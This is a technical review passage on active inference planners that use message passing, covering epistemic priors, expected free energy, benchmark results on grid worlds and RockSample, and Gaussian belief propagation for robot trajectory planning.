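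The drawback is that every type of node needs two message rules, one for ordinary inference and one for planning. Anyone adding a new kind of factor to the software must derive both, and the program has to switch from one to the other as future steps become past ones. De Vries and colleagues also consider it inelegant that the objective depends on where in the graph a calculation takes place.

### The 2025 theorem

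In their paper of April 2025, de Vries and colleagues changed the model and left the objective alone. They multiply the usual model p and the goal factor p̂(x) by three further factors, called epistemic priors:

```
p̃(u)    = exp(  H[ q(x|u) ] )
p̃(x)    = exp( −H[ q(y|x) ] )
p̃(y,x)  = exp(  KL[ q(θ|y,x) ‖ q(θ|x) ] )
```

The first favours plans that leave the future state uncertain, which they interpret as keeping options open. The second favours states in which observations are predictable, and the third favours observations that change the beliefs about θ. The theorem states that the ordinary free energy of this enlarged model is

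```
F[q] = E[ G(u) ] + E[ log( q(y,x,θ,u) / p(y,x,θ,u) ) ]
```

The first term is the expected free energy, averaged over plans. The second, called complexity, penalizes beliefs that depart from the model's predictions.

The proof consists of matching terms. Free energy contains minus the average logarithm of every factor in the model. For the goal factor and the epistemic priors, this gives

```
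− E[log p̂(x)] − E[log p̃(u)]   =   E[ KL[ q(x|u) ‖ p̂(x) ] ]         risk
− E[log p̃(x)]                  =   E[ H[ q(y|x) ] ]                 ambiguity
− E[log p̃(y,x)]                =  −E[ KL[ q(θ|y,x) ‖ q(θ|x) ] ]     minus novelty
```

and the remaining factors give the complexity.

The theorem is true almost by construction, since each prior is the exponential of the term it is meant to produce. One could add any other bonus to the free energy in the same way. The theorem is useful in practice because the planner needs only one objective, so in principle the same message rules apply to the past and the future.

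It also gives a formula for the best distribution over plans, which is proportional to p(u) exp(−G(u) − B(u)), where B(u) is the complexity under plan u. De Vries and colleagues interpret B(u) as a way to limit the damage when a planner must approximate, for example to answer within five milliseconds. They suggest that the same theory could decide whether a node should compute a message, by comparing the expected free energy of sending it with that of not sending it. They do not explain how a node could make this comparison without doing the computation it is meant to avoid.

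### What the journal version changed

The 2026 version, which Nuijten and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, turns the theorem into a proposition and adds the assumption that, once the states are given, the beliefs about observations and parameters do not depend on the actions. This is reasonable if θ is the message on a sign, but not if θ is the position of a door. A robot that pushes against a wall and does not move can conclude that there is no door there only if it remembers that it pushed.

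The new version also distinguishes plans from policies, and it redefines ambiguity. The April version measured the uncertainty about observations given the state, H[q(y|x)], while the new one also conditions on the parameters θ and averages over them. The change matters because novelty cancels out under the April definition. The uncertainty about y given x consists of noise plus what y would reveal about θ, so subtracting the novelty leaves only the noise.

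The effect is easy to see for a θ with two equally likely values. The table shows ambiguity minus novelty in nats, so lower is better:

| What the robot looks at | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A sign that is always right | 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 | 0 − 0.69 = −0.69 |
| A sign that is right 90% of the time | 0.69 − 0.37 = 0.33 | 0.33 − 0.37 = −0.04 |
| A blank wall | 0 | 0 |
| A screen that shows random noise | 0.69 | 0.69 |

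Under the April definition, a perfect sign is no better than a blank wall, and a 90% accurate sign is worse. The 2026 definition fixes this for accurate signs, but it still penalises noise so heavily that the 90% accurate sign rates only 0.04 nats better than the wall, and a sign that is right less than about 89% of the time would rate worse than the wall. The version with goals on observations, G′, does not have this problem, because it contains the full 0.37 nats.

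### Priors that depend on the answer

The epistemic priors contain q, the distribution that inference is supposed to find, so unlike ordinary priors they are not fixed before inference begins. How much the robot will learn from a sign depends on where it expects to be and what it expects to know by then. These expectations depend on its plan, which depends on the priors.

De Vries and colleagues acknowledged that computing and updating these priors would not be straightforward, and left it to later work. In August 2025, Nuijten and colleagues published the first implementation, in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*. Their algorithm breaks the circle by iteration:

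1. Start with uninformative beliefs.
2. Compute the epistemic priors from the current beliefs.
3. Pass messages on the graph with these priors to get new beliefs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

They leave out θ, so only two of the three priors remain. If the beliefs have the same structure as the model, these priors split into one factor per time step:

```
p̃(uₜ) ∝ exp(  H[ q(xₜ, xₜ₋₁ | uₜ) ] − H[ q(xₜ₋₁ | uₜ) ] )
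p̃(xₜ) ∝ exp( −H[ q(yₜ | xₜ) ] )
```

This suits distributed planning because a node can compute each prior from the beliefs next to it. It is less suitable for interruptible planning because uninformative initial beliefs make both priors flat, so the first round of the algorithm is ordinary inference with no added value for information. A planner stopped after that round would return the kind of answer the priors were meant to improve.

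Nuijten and colleagues have no proof that the iteration converges. In the two examples they plot, the Bethe free energy settles at a constant value, but in one it rises along the way, which is another exception to the idea that every message reduces free energy.

### A risky grid and a locked door

They compared this agent with KL control, which in their experiments means the same message passing without the epistemic priors. Both agents knew the dynamics. In the first task, the shortest path across a grid led through cells with random transitions, from which the agent could fall into a trap. A longer path avoided these cells. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into a trap.

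Over 100 episodes, the agent with epistemic priors took the safe path every time and averaged a reward of 1.00. The KL-control agent tried the short path and averaged 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.77. An appendix gives its success rate as 21%, which does not fit that average and standard deviation. If episodes that reached neither the goal nor a trap earned 0, the average and standard deviation imply that the agent reached the goal in about 43% of episodes and a trap in about 21%.

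The difference in reward is large, but the explanation for it is less convincing. Nuijten and colleagues attribute the safe behaviour to priors that penalise uncertain transitions. But the formula for p̃(uₜ) favours uncertain transitions, giving an action with two equally likely outcomes twice the weight of one with a certain outcome. The other prior, which penalises noisy observations, may have kept the agent off the short path, because the grid also had observation noise. The experiment removed both priors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

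The second task used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds for testing agents. In a 4 × 4 room, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The positions changed in every episode, and the agent could see only part of the room at a time. With five actions and a horizon of 25 steps, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible plans and about 10³⁴ possible views at each step, so neither scoring every plan nor searching a tree is feasible. Message passing handled the task because the model has separate variables for the agent's position and direction, the key, the door and each visible cell.

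| Measure, average of 200 episodes | KL control | With epistemic priors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Steps until the key is in view | 2.00 | 1.28 |

Both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence from 2025 that planners of this kind can scale to long horizons, although the paper gives no running times. It is weaker evidence about information seeking. In the standard version of MiniGrid, the positions of the agent, the key and the door determine what the agent sees. If the agent's model works the same way, no state is ambiguous, so the ambiguity prior is flat. This implementation also has no novelty term, so it is unclear why the agent found the key sooner.

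### A better baseline

KL control is also a weak baseline, because it overestimates the odds of favorable chance events and models the agent's later choices as partly random. The 2026 journal version by Nuijten and colleagues added a fairer baseline, which uses the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues without epistemic priors. It also tested two established active inference planners. These experiments use gradient descent, so they test the objective but not message passing.

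The first of three tasks was a T-maze with a perfectly reliable sign and four steps. The second was a version of the dial task from the previous section, in which the agent also had to visit a sign to learn which position was the goal. A wrong position carried a penalty of 1, and a safe option gave a reward of 0.33. The third was a larger door-key task on an 8 × 8 grid, where the agent saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it.

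| Method | T-maze, success | Dial task, average reward | Door-key, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain free energy | 48% | 0.33 | 4% |
| Planning correction | 52% | 0.18 | 89% |
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 1.00 | 89% |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 0.96 | cannot run |
| Scoring each plan | 100% | 0.56 | cannot run |

The first two tasks show that the priors can make a planner seek information. Planners using plain free energy or the planning correction never visited the sign. The planner that scores each plan visited it in only 66% of episodes of the dial task, because it did not account for being able to react to what it read.

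On the door-key task, the agent using the planning correction did as well without the priors as with them and took fewer steps, averaging 27 instead of 31. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the agent sees the key and the door as it moves around, so it doesn't need a detour to find them. This makes it more likely that the epistemic agent's lead on the smaller door-key task in 2025 came from KL control's weaknesses. It also suggests that epistemic priors matter mainly when information lies off the path to the goal, as it does in tasks built to test for information seeking.

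The first experiment, on the T-maze, did not use a factorised model. The program stored the beliefs in full tables, which needed 180,256 numbers for four steps and would need about 26 billion for eight. For the other two tasks, it used separate beliefs for each time step, which makes the number of parameters grow in proportion to the horizon. But the door-key version lets movement depend on the door's position, so it does not satisfy the proposition's assumption.

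None of these runs combined the epistemic priors with the planning correction, which *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* says proper planning over policies requires.

### A robot that does not know how it moves

The agents described so far knew their dynamics and chose from a few discrete actions. In *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent*, Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025) simulated a robot that had to learn how its controls affected its movement. The agent predicts its next position from its last two positions, its last two controls and the control it is about to apply. The unknown parameters θ are the weights in this prediction and the size of the noise. After each observation, a message updates the belief about θ.

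A special node in the graph sends the control variable a message equal to exp(−G(u)). To plan three steps ahead, the agent chains three of these nodes. Messages passed forwards and backwards between them create an intermediate goal for each step, so each node solves only a one-step problem.

Kouw and colleagues compared the active inference agent with a controller that used the same model but a standard control cost, which penalises only the distance to the goal and the size of the controls. In ten runs of 1,000 simulated seconds, the standard controller always used full power and usually arrived first, but had trouble stopping on the target. The active inference agent began with small movements and made larger ones as its uncertainty about their effects fell. It arrived later, but predicted its observations better throughout and ended up closer to the target.

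They describe the small early movements as a form of caution, which fits the formula better than curiosity does. In one dimension, if s is the variance of the predicted position and g is the variance that the goal allows, the part of the cost that depends on uncertainty is roughly

```
− ½ log s  +  s / (2g)
```

The first term rewards uncertain predictions because they offer more to learn, while the second penalises them for missing the target. The sum is lowest when s equals g. In the experiment, g was one millionth, while the sensor noise alone had a variance of one thousandth. The predictions were therefore always much less certain than the goal, so the agent always preferred the more predictable action. With a larger g, the agent might have explored.

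This is also only partly a message-passing result, because Kouw and colleagues derived the message with the expected free energy separately and built it into the node. They point out that it does not come from minimising the Bethe free energy.

### Is the value of information derived or assumed?

Active inference is supposed to derive all behaviour from minimising free energy. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley objected that information seeking does not follow from this principle. Carrying ordinary free energy forward to observations that have not happened yet gives the first of these two expressions, while expected free energy is the second:

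```
ordinary free energy of the future:   E[ log q(x|y) − log p(x,y) ]

expected free energy:                 E[ log q(x)   − log p(x,y) ]
```

The first minus the second is E[log q(x|y) − log q(x)], the expected information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the ordinary quantity minus the information gain. They argued that the ordinary quantity discourages exploration, so the curiosity comes from how expected free energy is defined. They proposed a different objective, which measures the divergence between an agent's predicted and desired futures.

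Friston and colleagues trace the form of expected free energy to the theory's underlying physics, in a version of the free energy principle that deals with whole paths through time. They add that expected free energy combines the aims of Bayesian decision theory and optimal experimental design. The physics argument describes how certain physical systems behave, so even if it is right, it gives an engineer little reason to build a robot that behaves the same way. The derivation is also still a research topic. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) says that expected free energy can be justified by the intuitive plausibility of its various formulas, and sets out to formalise the problem of deriving them all from one definition.

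The 2025 theorem obtains expected free energy from ordinary free energy, which seems to make it a stronger reply. Nuijten and colleagues say openly that they constructed the epistemic priors to produce this result, so anyone who accepted the objection of Millidge and colleagues could now ask why an agent's model should contain these priors.

In a later paper, from 2021, Millidge and colleagues traced exploration to the entropy of the predicted observations. Van de Laar and colleagues also replied to this, saying that their constrained free energy has no such term and the agent still goes to the sign. This is a weak counterexample if, as the lever example suggests, the constraint rewards predictability rather than information.

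The dispute makes no difference in some models. Kouw and colleagues found that their robot would choose the same actions with a standard free energy. The noise in its observations does not depend on the action, so the information gain and the entropy of the predicted observation differ only by a constant.

An engineer can accept the objection and still use the term, because giving a planner a bonus for information is a sensible heuristic however it was derived. A more useful test would compare this approach with POMDP planners that search over beliefs, where information is worth exactly as much as it improves the expected reward. None of the experiments above included such a planner.

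## Information-seeking policies by message passing, 2026

At the start of 2026, a message-passing planner could have either the planning correction, which stops it from treating its own later actions as random, or the epistemic priors, which make it seek information, but no published algorithm had both. In June, Nuijten and colleagues combined them in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*. On three small grid worlds, their planner did at least as well as every other message-passing method they tried, and much better on two of the three worlds.

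### Why the 2025 theorem was not enough

De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues published a theorem in 2025 that gives a probability for each fixed sequence of actions. A planner that uses the theorem compares these sequences, so it undervalues any first action that helps only if the planner can react to what happens next.

Part of the remedy is to infer future states and actions together. The joint distribution contains q(uₜ | xₜ₋₁), which is a policy. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, tested this on another version of the dial task, in which a sign shows which of two positions is the goal. Planners without epistemic priors did not look for the sign. A planner with the priors reliably reached the goal, but only if its later actions could depend on later states. When the algorithm forced actions and states to be independent, the planner could not use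 the information from the sign.

A weakness of their method is that it lets later actions depend on θ, the goal's position, even along paths that never visit the sign. The planner therefore evaluates every path as if θ will be known, and only the epistemic priors favor paths that visit the sign.

Joint inference also leaves the objective unchanged. Free energy falls when actions become more random, so having several equally good actions is still treated as an advantage, as it was under marginal inference in the button problem. Removing that advantage requires the planning correction, H(uₜ | xₜ₋₁).

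### Turning the priors into entropies

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, a November 2025 workshop paper by Nuijten and Lukashchuk, prepared the combination by rewriting the free energy with epistemic priors as ordinary free energy plus a few entropies. This put active inference in the same table as marginal, MAP and planning inference, but in a separate row from planning and without the planning correction. The paper reports no experiments.

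The rewriting also exposed the problem with the April 2025 definition of ambiguity. Nuijten and Lukashchuk noticed that parts of two priors cancel, so a single prior on xₜ and θ can replace both. This cancellation, which they presented as a simplification, removes the reward for learning about θ.

The June paper uses the corrected definition, and adds the planning correction. Each objective is the ordinary free energy plus these terms at every step:

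```
marginal inference:         0

cross-entropy planning:     H(uₜ | xₜ₋₁)

risk-minimising planning:   H(uₜ | xₜ₋₁) − H(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ)

full EFE planning:          H(uₜ | xₜ₋₁) − H(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ)
                            + 2 H(yₜ | xₜ, θ) − H(yₜ | xₜ)
```

The last two terms are ambiguity minus novelty. Ambiguity is H(yₜ | xₜ, θ) and novelty is H(yₜ | xₜ) − H(yₜ | xₜ, θ), so H(yₜ | xₜ, θ) appears twice. Dropping H(uₜ | xₜ₋₁) from the last objective gives the free energy in the 2026 journal version of the theorem. With the April 2025 definition of ambiguity, the last line would be only H(yₜ | xₜ, θ).

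### Does the planner maximise expected reward?

Nuijten and colleagues describe cross-entropy planning as maximising expected reward, which is right only if the planner has to assume the true transitions. To see why, take a model with no θ or observations, a known starting state, a uniform action prior and goal factors proportional to exp(R(x)). Up to a constant, its free energy is

```
Σ E[ log q(uₜ|xₜ₋₁) ]  +  Σ E[ log( q(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,uₜ) / p(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,uₜ) ) ]  −  Σ E[ R(xₜ) ]
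t                          t                                              t
```

The first sum is minus the planning correction, so adding the correction removes it. This leaves

```
Σ E[ KL[ q(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,uₜ) ‖ p(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,uₜ) ] ]  −  Σ E[ R(xₜ) ]
t                                               t
```

The first term is the divergence between the transitions the planner assumes and the true ones. It disappears only if the two are required to be the same.

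The paper's main text treats every term except the reward term as a constant. The appendix is more careful. It starts from the exponential utility of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues and shows that planning minimises the reward term "along with the dynamics and entropy terms". These extra terms are constant only if the transitions are fixed, but the algorithm changes the transitions by multiplying each probability by a message from the future, which makes favourable outcomes more probable.

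The transition term in the third objective adds a different distortion, because it rewards actions with uncertain outcomes. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a 30% chance of 3, the gamble is worth:

| Objective | True transitions | Transitions free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy planning | 0.90 | 1.91 |
| Risk-minimising planning | 1.51 | 2.38 |

The sure reward is worth 1 throughout, so a "risk-minimising" planner takes the gamble even when given the true odds. In active inference, risk means a mismatch with the preferred distribution over states, which gives some weight to both outcomes. Minimising it therefore may not make a robot avoid danger.

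### Channels

The added entropies are awkward for message passing. A conditional distribution such as q(y | x) is a ratio of two beliefs, and the ordinary message rules do not handle entropies of such ratios. The solution is an auxiliary distribution r, which the paper calls a channel:

```
H(y | x) = min E[ −log r(y | x) ]
            r
```

The minimum is at r = q(y | x), so nothing is lost by the substitution. For a given r, the right-hand side is an average of a fixed function, which a factor can absorb. The November paper had one channel per step, and the June paper has four. They change the observation and transition factors to

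```
observation:   p(yₜ|xₜ,θ) · r(yₜ|xₜ,θ)² / r(yₜ|xₜ)

transition:    p(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,uₜ,θ) · r(uₜ|xₜ₋₁) / r(xₜ|xₜ₋₁,uₜ)
```

Entropies with a plus sign put their channel on top, and those with a minus sign put it underneath. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set all channels to uniform distributions.
2. Pass sum-product messages with the modified factors.
3. Set each channel to the matching conditional distribution under the new beliefs.
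4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take the most probable first action.

With only the channel r(uₜ | xₜ₋₁), this is a version of value belief propagation. In the button problem, the buttons on the left work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and those on the right both work with probability 0.6. The messages for the two sides are:

| Pass | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
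| 3 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

In the first pass the channel is uniform, so the planner averages over the buttons and prefers the right. The channel then shifts towards the better button, and from the second pass on, the planner prefers the left. As with the earlier algorithms, stopping after the first pass gives the same answer as ordinary belief propagation.

### Why the updates need damping

Channels underneath a factor can make the updates oscillate. In the gamble, the first pass gives the planner a 90% belief that it will win. In the second pass, the transition factor divides by this belief, which returns the belief to exactly 50%. The third pass gives 90% again, and the belief continues to alternate between these two values indefinitely.

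The algorithm therefore damps each channel by multiplying powers of its old and new values:

```
r ∝ r_old^(1−λ) · r_new^λ
```

With λ = 0.5, the belief in the gamble goes straight to its fixed point of 75%, although the true probability is still 30%. Longer problems have no such simple choice of λ. Nuijten and colleagues tried six values from 0.25 to 0.9, with five random seeds each. On one grid world, the full method converged in every run at λ = 0.9 but in only 20% of runs at 0.25. The risk-minimising method converged there only with λ below 0.5.

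λ was chosen separately for each method and each environment. Having to tune it in advance is a serious drawback for a robot in an unfamiliar setting. The algorithm also has no convergence theory, because the usual results for belief propagation do not cover an objective that is minimised over some channels and maximised over others.

### Optimism about sensors

The observation channels cause a less visible problem by making the planner overconfident in its sensor. Suppose θ has two equally likely values and a sensor reports the right one 75% of the time. In each update, the modified factor multiplies the sensor's true probabilities by the square of the channel, and the channel then copies the result. Without damping, the planner's belief that the sensor will be right rises from 75% to 96% and then to 99.95%. Damping slows the increase but doesn't stop it.

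The planner thus comes to expect a perfect reading, just as it came to expect good luck in the gamble. The free energy includes a penalty for this, but the penalty is too small to prevent it. The table compares the information in a reading with the planner's score for it, in nats relative to no reading:

| Sensor accuracy | True information | Score with a fixed sensor model | Score under the message rules |
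|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.13 | −0.43 | 0.41 |

The objective with a fixed sensor model undervalues noisy readings, as the previous section showed, while the message rules overvalue them. Overvaluing them may be more useful in practice because it leads the planner to use imperfect sensors, but it could also make the planner waste a lot of time on a poor one.

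### The messages that the planner leaves out

The unknown θ is connected to the factors at every step, which would normally create loops in the graph. Nuijten and colleagues avoid this by sending no messages from future steps to θ. The robot updates its belief about θ only when a real observation arrives, and keeps it fixed while planning.

This is partly reasonable, because an imagined observation is not evidence, but it causes three problems. First, the planner treats θ as if it took a new random value at every step. Suppose exactly one of two squares is a pit, with equal probability. A path across both squares is certain to fail, but the planner multiplies the two 50% chances of safety and gives the path a 25% chance of success.

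Second, the planner can count the same information more than once. It compares the reading at every step with the same starting belief, so it credits a plan to read a perfect sign twice with 0.69 nats for each reading. The 2015 planner had the same flaw. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* accepts this double counting in its own method, and notes that replanning after each real observation limits the error.

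The third drawback matters most when comparing this planner with others. The policy q(uₜ | xₜ₋₁) depends on the state, which in these tests is mainly the robot's position, but not on what the robot will have observed by then. The planner therefore cannot evaluate a policy such as "check the rock, and collect it only if it is good". Instead, the robot checks the rock because of the novelty bonus, then replans with what it has learned.

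The October paper on parameter learning extends the method to a robot that must learn how its sensors and movements work. Here θ is a table of probabilities, and the usual approximation would treat it as independent of the states and observations, which would make the novelty term zero. To avoid this, the method gives each future step its own copy of the table, fixed at the current belief. In two grid worlds where only a planner that learned the model could find the safe route, the paper's planner reached the goal in every episode. The other message-passing planners stopped improving or took the risky route.

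### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested five methods on 1,000 episodes in each of three environments. In all three, the robot has to find out something about the layout and has actions for doing so.

In Frozen Lake, the robot crosses a 4 × 4 grid with two hidden holes, and slips on 10% of its moves. It gets noisy readings of every square. A scan action takes one step and makes all later readings almost perfect.

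RockSample also uses a 4 × 4 grid, with three rocks in known positions. Each rock is good or bad with equal probability. The reward is 2 for collecting a good rock, −3 for collecting a bad one, and 1 for leaving the grid. The robot can check a rock from anywhere. The check is always right from the same square and right 85% of the time from one square away, and its accuracy falls towards 50% at greater distances.

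Wumpus World is a 5 × 5 grid with four pits, a monster and some gold. The robot can sense a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the monster, but it is unsure of its position. A scan makes the readings more accurate for one step only. Even a perfect reading does not show which neighbouring square has the pit.

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
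|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Alternating method of 2025 | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full EFE planning | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Adding the planning correction to belief propagation made little difference. The gain on Frozen Lake was within the margin of error, and the result on Wumpus World rose from almost zero to 5.5%.

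The transition term helped only on Wumpus World. Nuijten and colleagues attribute this to the random slips, but slips affect only 1% of moves there, compared with 10% on Frozen Lake, where the term did not help. The example episodes suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the first two methods stay near the start until time runs out, while the risk-minimising planner wanders and sometimes finds the gold. Its messages also converged in at most 40% of the runs used to choose λ, which makes it an unreliable baseline.

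The alternating method is the 2025 algorithm that recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of message passing. It rewards unambiguous observations but has no novelty term. That is enough on Frozen Lake, because a scan makes all later observations less ambiguous. In RockSample, a check yields only one reading, and its value lies in what it reveals about θ. The alternating planner never checks a rock and goes straight to the exit, like the three methods above it in the table. The full planner collects 98.7% of the good rocks.

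This is strong evidence that the novelty term matters. Nuijten and colleagues also conclude that capturing novelty requires their joint treatment of beliefs and channels, but the experiment cannot show this because the alternating method has no novelty term. The obvious test would be to add the term to that method.

The experiments do not show that a planner needs both corrections. According to the abstract, the full method beats versions that omit either one, but the only version without the planning correction is belief propagation, which also omits the epistemic terms. A planner with epistemic priors but no planning correction solved Nuijten and de Vries's dial task. The button problem shows that the planning correction can matter in principle, but it is still unknown how often it matters for a planner that already seeks information.

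### What a POMDP solver would do

The most important gap in the evidence is that none of the five methods is a standard POMDP solver. Such a solver maximises the expected total of discounted rewards, the objective defined in *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025), with no bonus for information. But an optimal policy will still check the rocks, just as it would read the sign in the T-maze.

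The rewards in RockSample show why. Collecting an unknown rock has an expected value of ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −0.5, so without a check the robot should leave it alone. After a perfect check, the robot collects the rock only if it is good, which happens half the time, and earns 1 on average, so the check is worth 1. By the same calculation, a check that is right 85% of the time is worth about 0.63, and one that is right 75% of the time is worth 0.38. A single check that is right 60% of the time or less is worth nothing, because the robot would not act on it.

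An information bonus can only approximate these values, because it is positive even for a 60% check. The baselines score 1.00 because they cannot plan to react to a reading, so their failure does not show that a planner needs a bonus.

The full planner's score in RockSample is the best possible. A robot that knew every rock's quality would average 3 × ½ × 2 + 1 = 4.00, and the planner's extra 0.01 is luck. This score is easy to reach because steps carry no penalty and a check on the rock's own square is exact, so a robot can walk to each rock, check it and collect it if it is good. A POMDP solver could do no better. On Wumpus World, where nobody knows the best possible success rate, running one would show whether 40.7% is close to the limit.

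POMDP researchers have used much larger versions of RockSample for years. Smith and Simmons introduced the problem in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (2004). A survey, *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), compares search methods on a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) applied expected free energy to an 11 × 11 grid with eleven rocks, but relied on a hand-made rule for choosing promising actions. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) handles two robots on a 20 × 20 grid with twenty rocks and 625 joint actions, planning each step in 0.01 to 1 second.

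| Work | Grid | Rocks | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuijten and colleagues | 4 × 4 | 3 | 128 |
| *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* | 7 × 7 | 8 | 12,544 |
| *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* | 11 × 11 | 11 | 247,808 |
| *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* | 20 × 20, two robots | 20 | about 170 billion |

The scores are not comparable. In the standard version, which *B³RTDP* (2022) describes, a good rock and the exit are each worth 10 and a bad rock is worth −10, and researchers usually report discounted totals. But a direct test would be easy to arrange, because the problem has only 128 states. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) notes that researchers often use an offline solver called SARSOP to calibrate other planners on small and moderate problems.

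### How far the method scales

The June planner lists every possible θ, and each extra rock doubles the length of the list. Three rocks give 8 entries, eight rocks give 256, and twenty give about a million. Giving each rock its own variable would avoid this doubling, but the tests do not include that version.

The robot's state is also a single variable. Nuijten and Lukashchuk point out that the computation per step grows with the square of the number of states, multiplied by the number of actions and the size of θ. For Wumpus World, with 50 states, 5 actions and 25 layouts, this comes to about 310,000 combinations per step. They consider it misleading to describe the computation only by the number of variables, as earlier work did, and expect larger problems to require splitting the state into parts.

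All three environments have a single robot, and every factor uses the same shared belief about θ. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about distributed planning. They don't measure how good the planner's action is at different stopping times either.

### A continuous case

Message passing can also handle sensing decisions for continuous states. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference-Enabled Agentic Closed-Loop ISAC with Long-Horizon Planning*, simulated a radio base station that steers a robot or drone. (ISAC stands for integrated sensing and communication.) Ten times a second, the station chooses an acceleration command and the bandwidth for the next measurement of the robot's position. More bandwidth gives a more accurate measurement but carries a larger penalty. A neural network predicts the accuracy for each position and bandwidth.

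The robot's motion is linear with Gaussian noise, so the messages are Gaussians. One sweep runs back from the planning horizon, ten steps ahead. A forward sweep then picks the command and the bandwidth. The station carries out the first step and plans again. In a simulated street, the average costs over ten runs were:

| Planner | Tracking | Control | Sensing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | 110.0 | 1.6 | 39.1 | 150.7 |
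| Random bandwidth | 206.6 | 3.7 | 32.8 | 243.0 |
| Greedy control | 82.1 | 1,357.7 | 38.0 | 1,477.8 |

The joint planner used more bandwidth where the radio signal gave poor position estimates, and less where it gave good ones. Extending the horizon from one step to ten cut its cost by 85%, and longer horizons brought no further gain. This is useful evidence for planning ahead with Gaussian messages, but the baselines are weak. One picks its bandwidth at random, and the other ignores the cost of control, which makes up over 90% of its total cost. A standard linear-quadratic controller with the same sensing rule would have been a better baseline.

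The planner also does not seek information in the sense of the June paper. Pan and colleagues call their objective expected free energy, but its formula is ordinary free energy with goal factors and has no term for information gain. The station uses bandwidth because its goal concerns the measured position, so measurement noise counts as tracking error. As a result, if the predicted position is far enough from the desired path (at least two metres with their settings), the message rules favour a less accurate measurement, because a wider spread of possible readings gives more probability to the desired one. The simulated robot followed a straight line at walking pace, so errors of that size were probably rare.

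## Robots that plan by exchanging Gaussian messages, 2018–2026

Gaussian messages are small enough for robots to exchange many times a second, so Gaussian belief propagation (GBP) suits teams without a central computer. For a robot that moves on a plane, with two numbers for its position and two for its velocity, a message has an information vector of four numbers and a precision matrix with ten distinct entries. Since 2022, researchers have used GBP to plan for teams of up to 30 simulated robots and for two real robot arms.

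These planners solve a narrower problem than the planners in the last two sections. Each robot knows its own state and how it moves, and must find a smooth, collision-free trajectory to a goal.

### A trajectory as a least-squares problem

Most of this work builds on GPMP2, a planner for a single robot. Mukadam, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous-time Gaussian process motion planning via probabilistic inference*, describe a trajectory by the robot's state at a few moments, called support states. (The journal version appeared in 2018.) Every factor in their graph has the form

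```
exp( −½ Λ h(x)² )
```

where h measures how far the trajectory is from satisfying some requirement, and the precision Λ sets how much this matters. Multiplying the factors and taking minus the logarithm gives ½ Σ Λ h², a sum of squares. The most probable trajectory is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squares, and MAP inference becomes a least-squares problem.

Two factors tie the first state to the start and the last state to the goal. A motion factor joins each pair of neighbouring states and penalises any departure from constant velocity. In one dimension, with a time step of one second and unit noise, its precision matrix over the errors in position and velocity is

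```
⎡ 12  −6 ⎤
⎣ −6   4 ⎦
```

Suppose the robot is at rest and has to be at rest one metre away a second later. The position error is 1 and the velocity error is 0, so the motion factor adds ½ × 12 = 6 to the objective. This is half the smallest possible integral of squared acceleration for this movement. The graph has no action variables because each motion factor is already based on the acceleration that minimises this integral between its two states.

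Obstacle factors represent the robot's body as a set of spheres. For each sphere, h is zero beyond a safety distance from the nearest obstacle and increases linearly as the sphere moves closer. With few support states, a robot could pass through a thin obstacle between two of them without penalty. GPMP2 avoids this by adding obstacle factors at intermediate times. The most probable position at each of these times depends only on the two neighbouring support states, so the extra factors need no extra variables.

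GPMP2 makes linear approximations of the obstacle costs, solves the resulting equations, and repeats. Each equation involves only neighbouring steps, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. Solving the equations by elimination amounts to one sweep of Gaussian messages in each direction along the chain. Mukadam and colleagues use an existing least-squares solver, which they consider more efficient than the message passing in earlier planners. They report that GPMP2 was several times faster than other leading planners, and that a version reusing earlier calculations replans about ten times faster than starting again. They also warn that this kind of optimisation finds only a locally optimal trajectory and may need to be run from several starting guesses.

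### Splitting the graph between robots

GPMP2 needs one computer to hold the whole graph. In *A Robot Web for Distributed Many-Device Localisation*, Murai, Ortiz and colleagues (2022) showed how a team of robots can divide such a graph among themselves. The robots work out where they are from their own movements and from sightings of each other. This localisation problem has the same least-squares form as GPMP2's planning problem.

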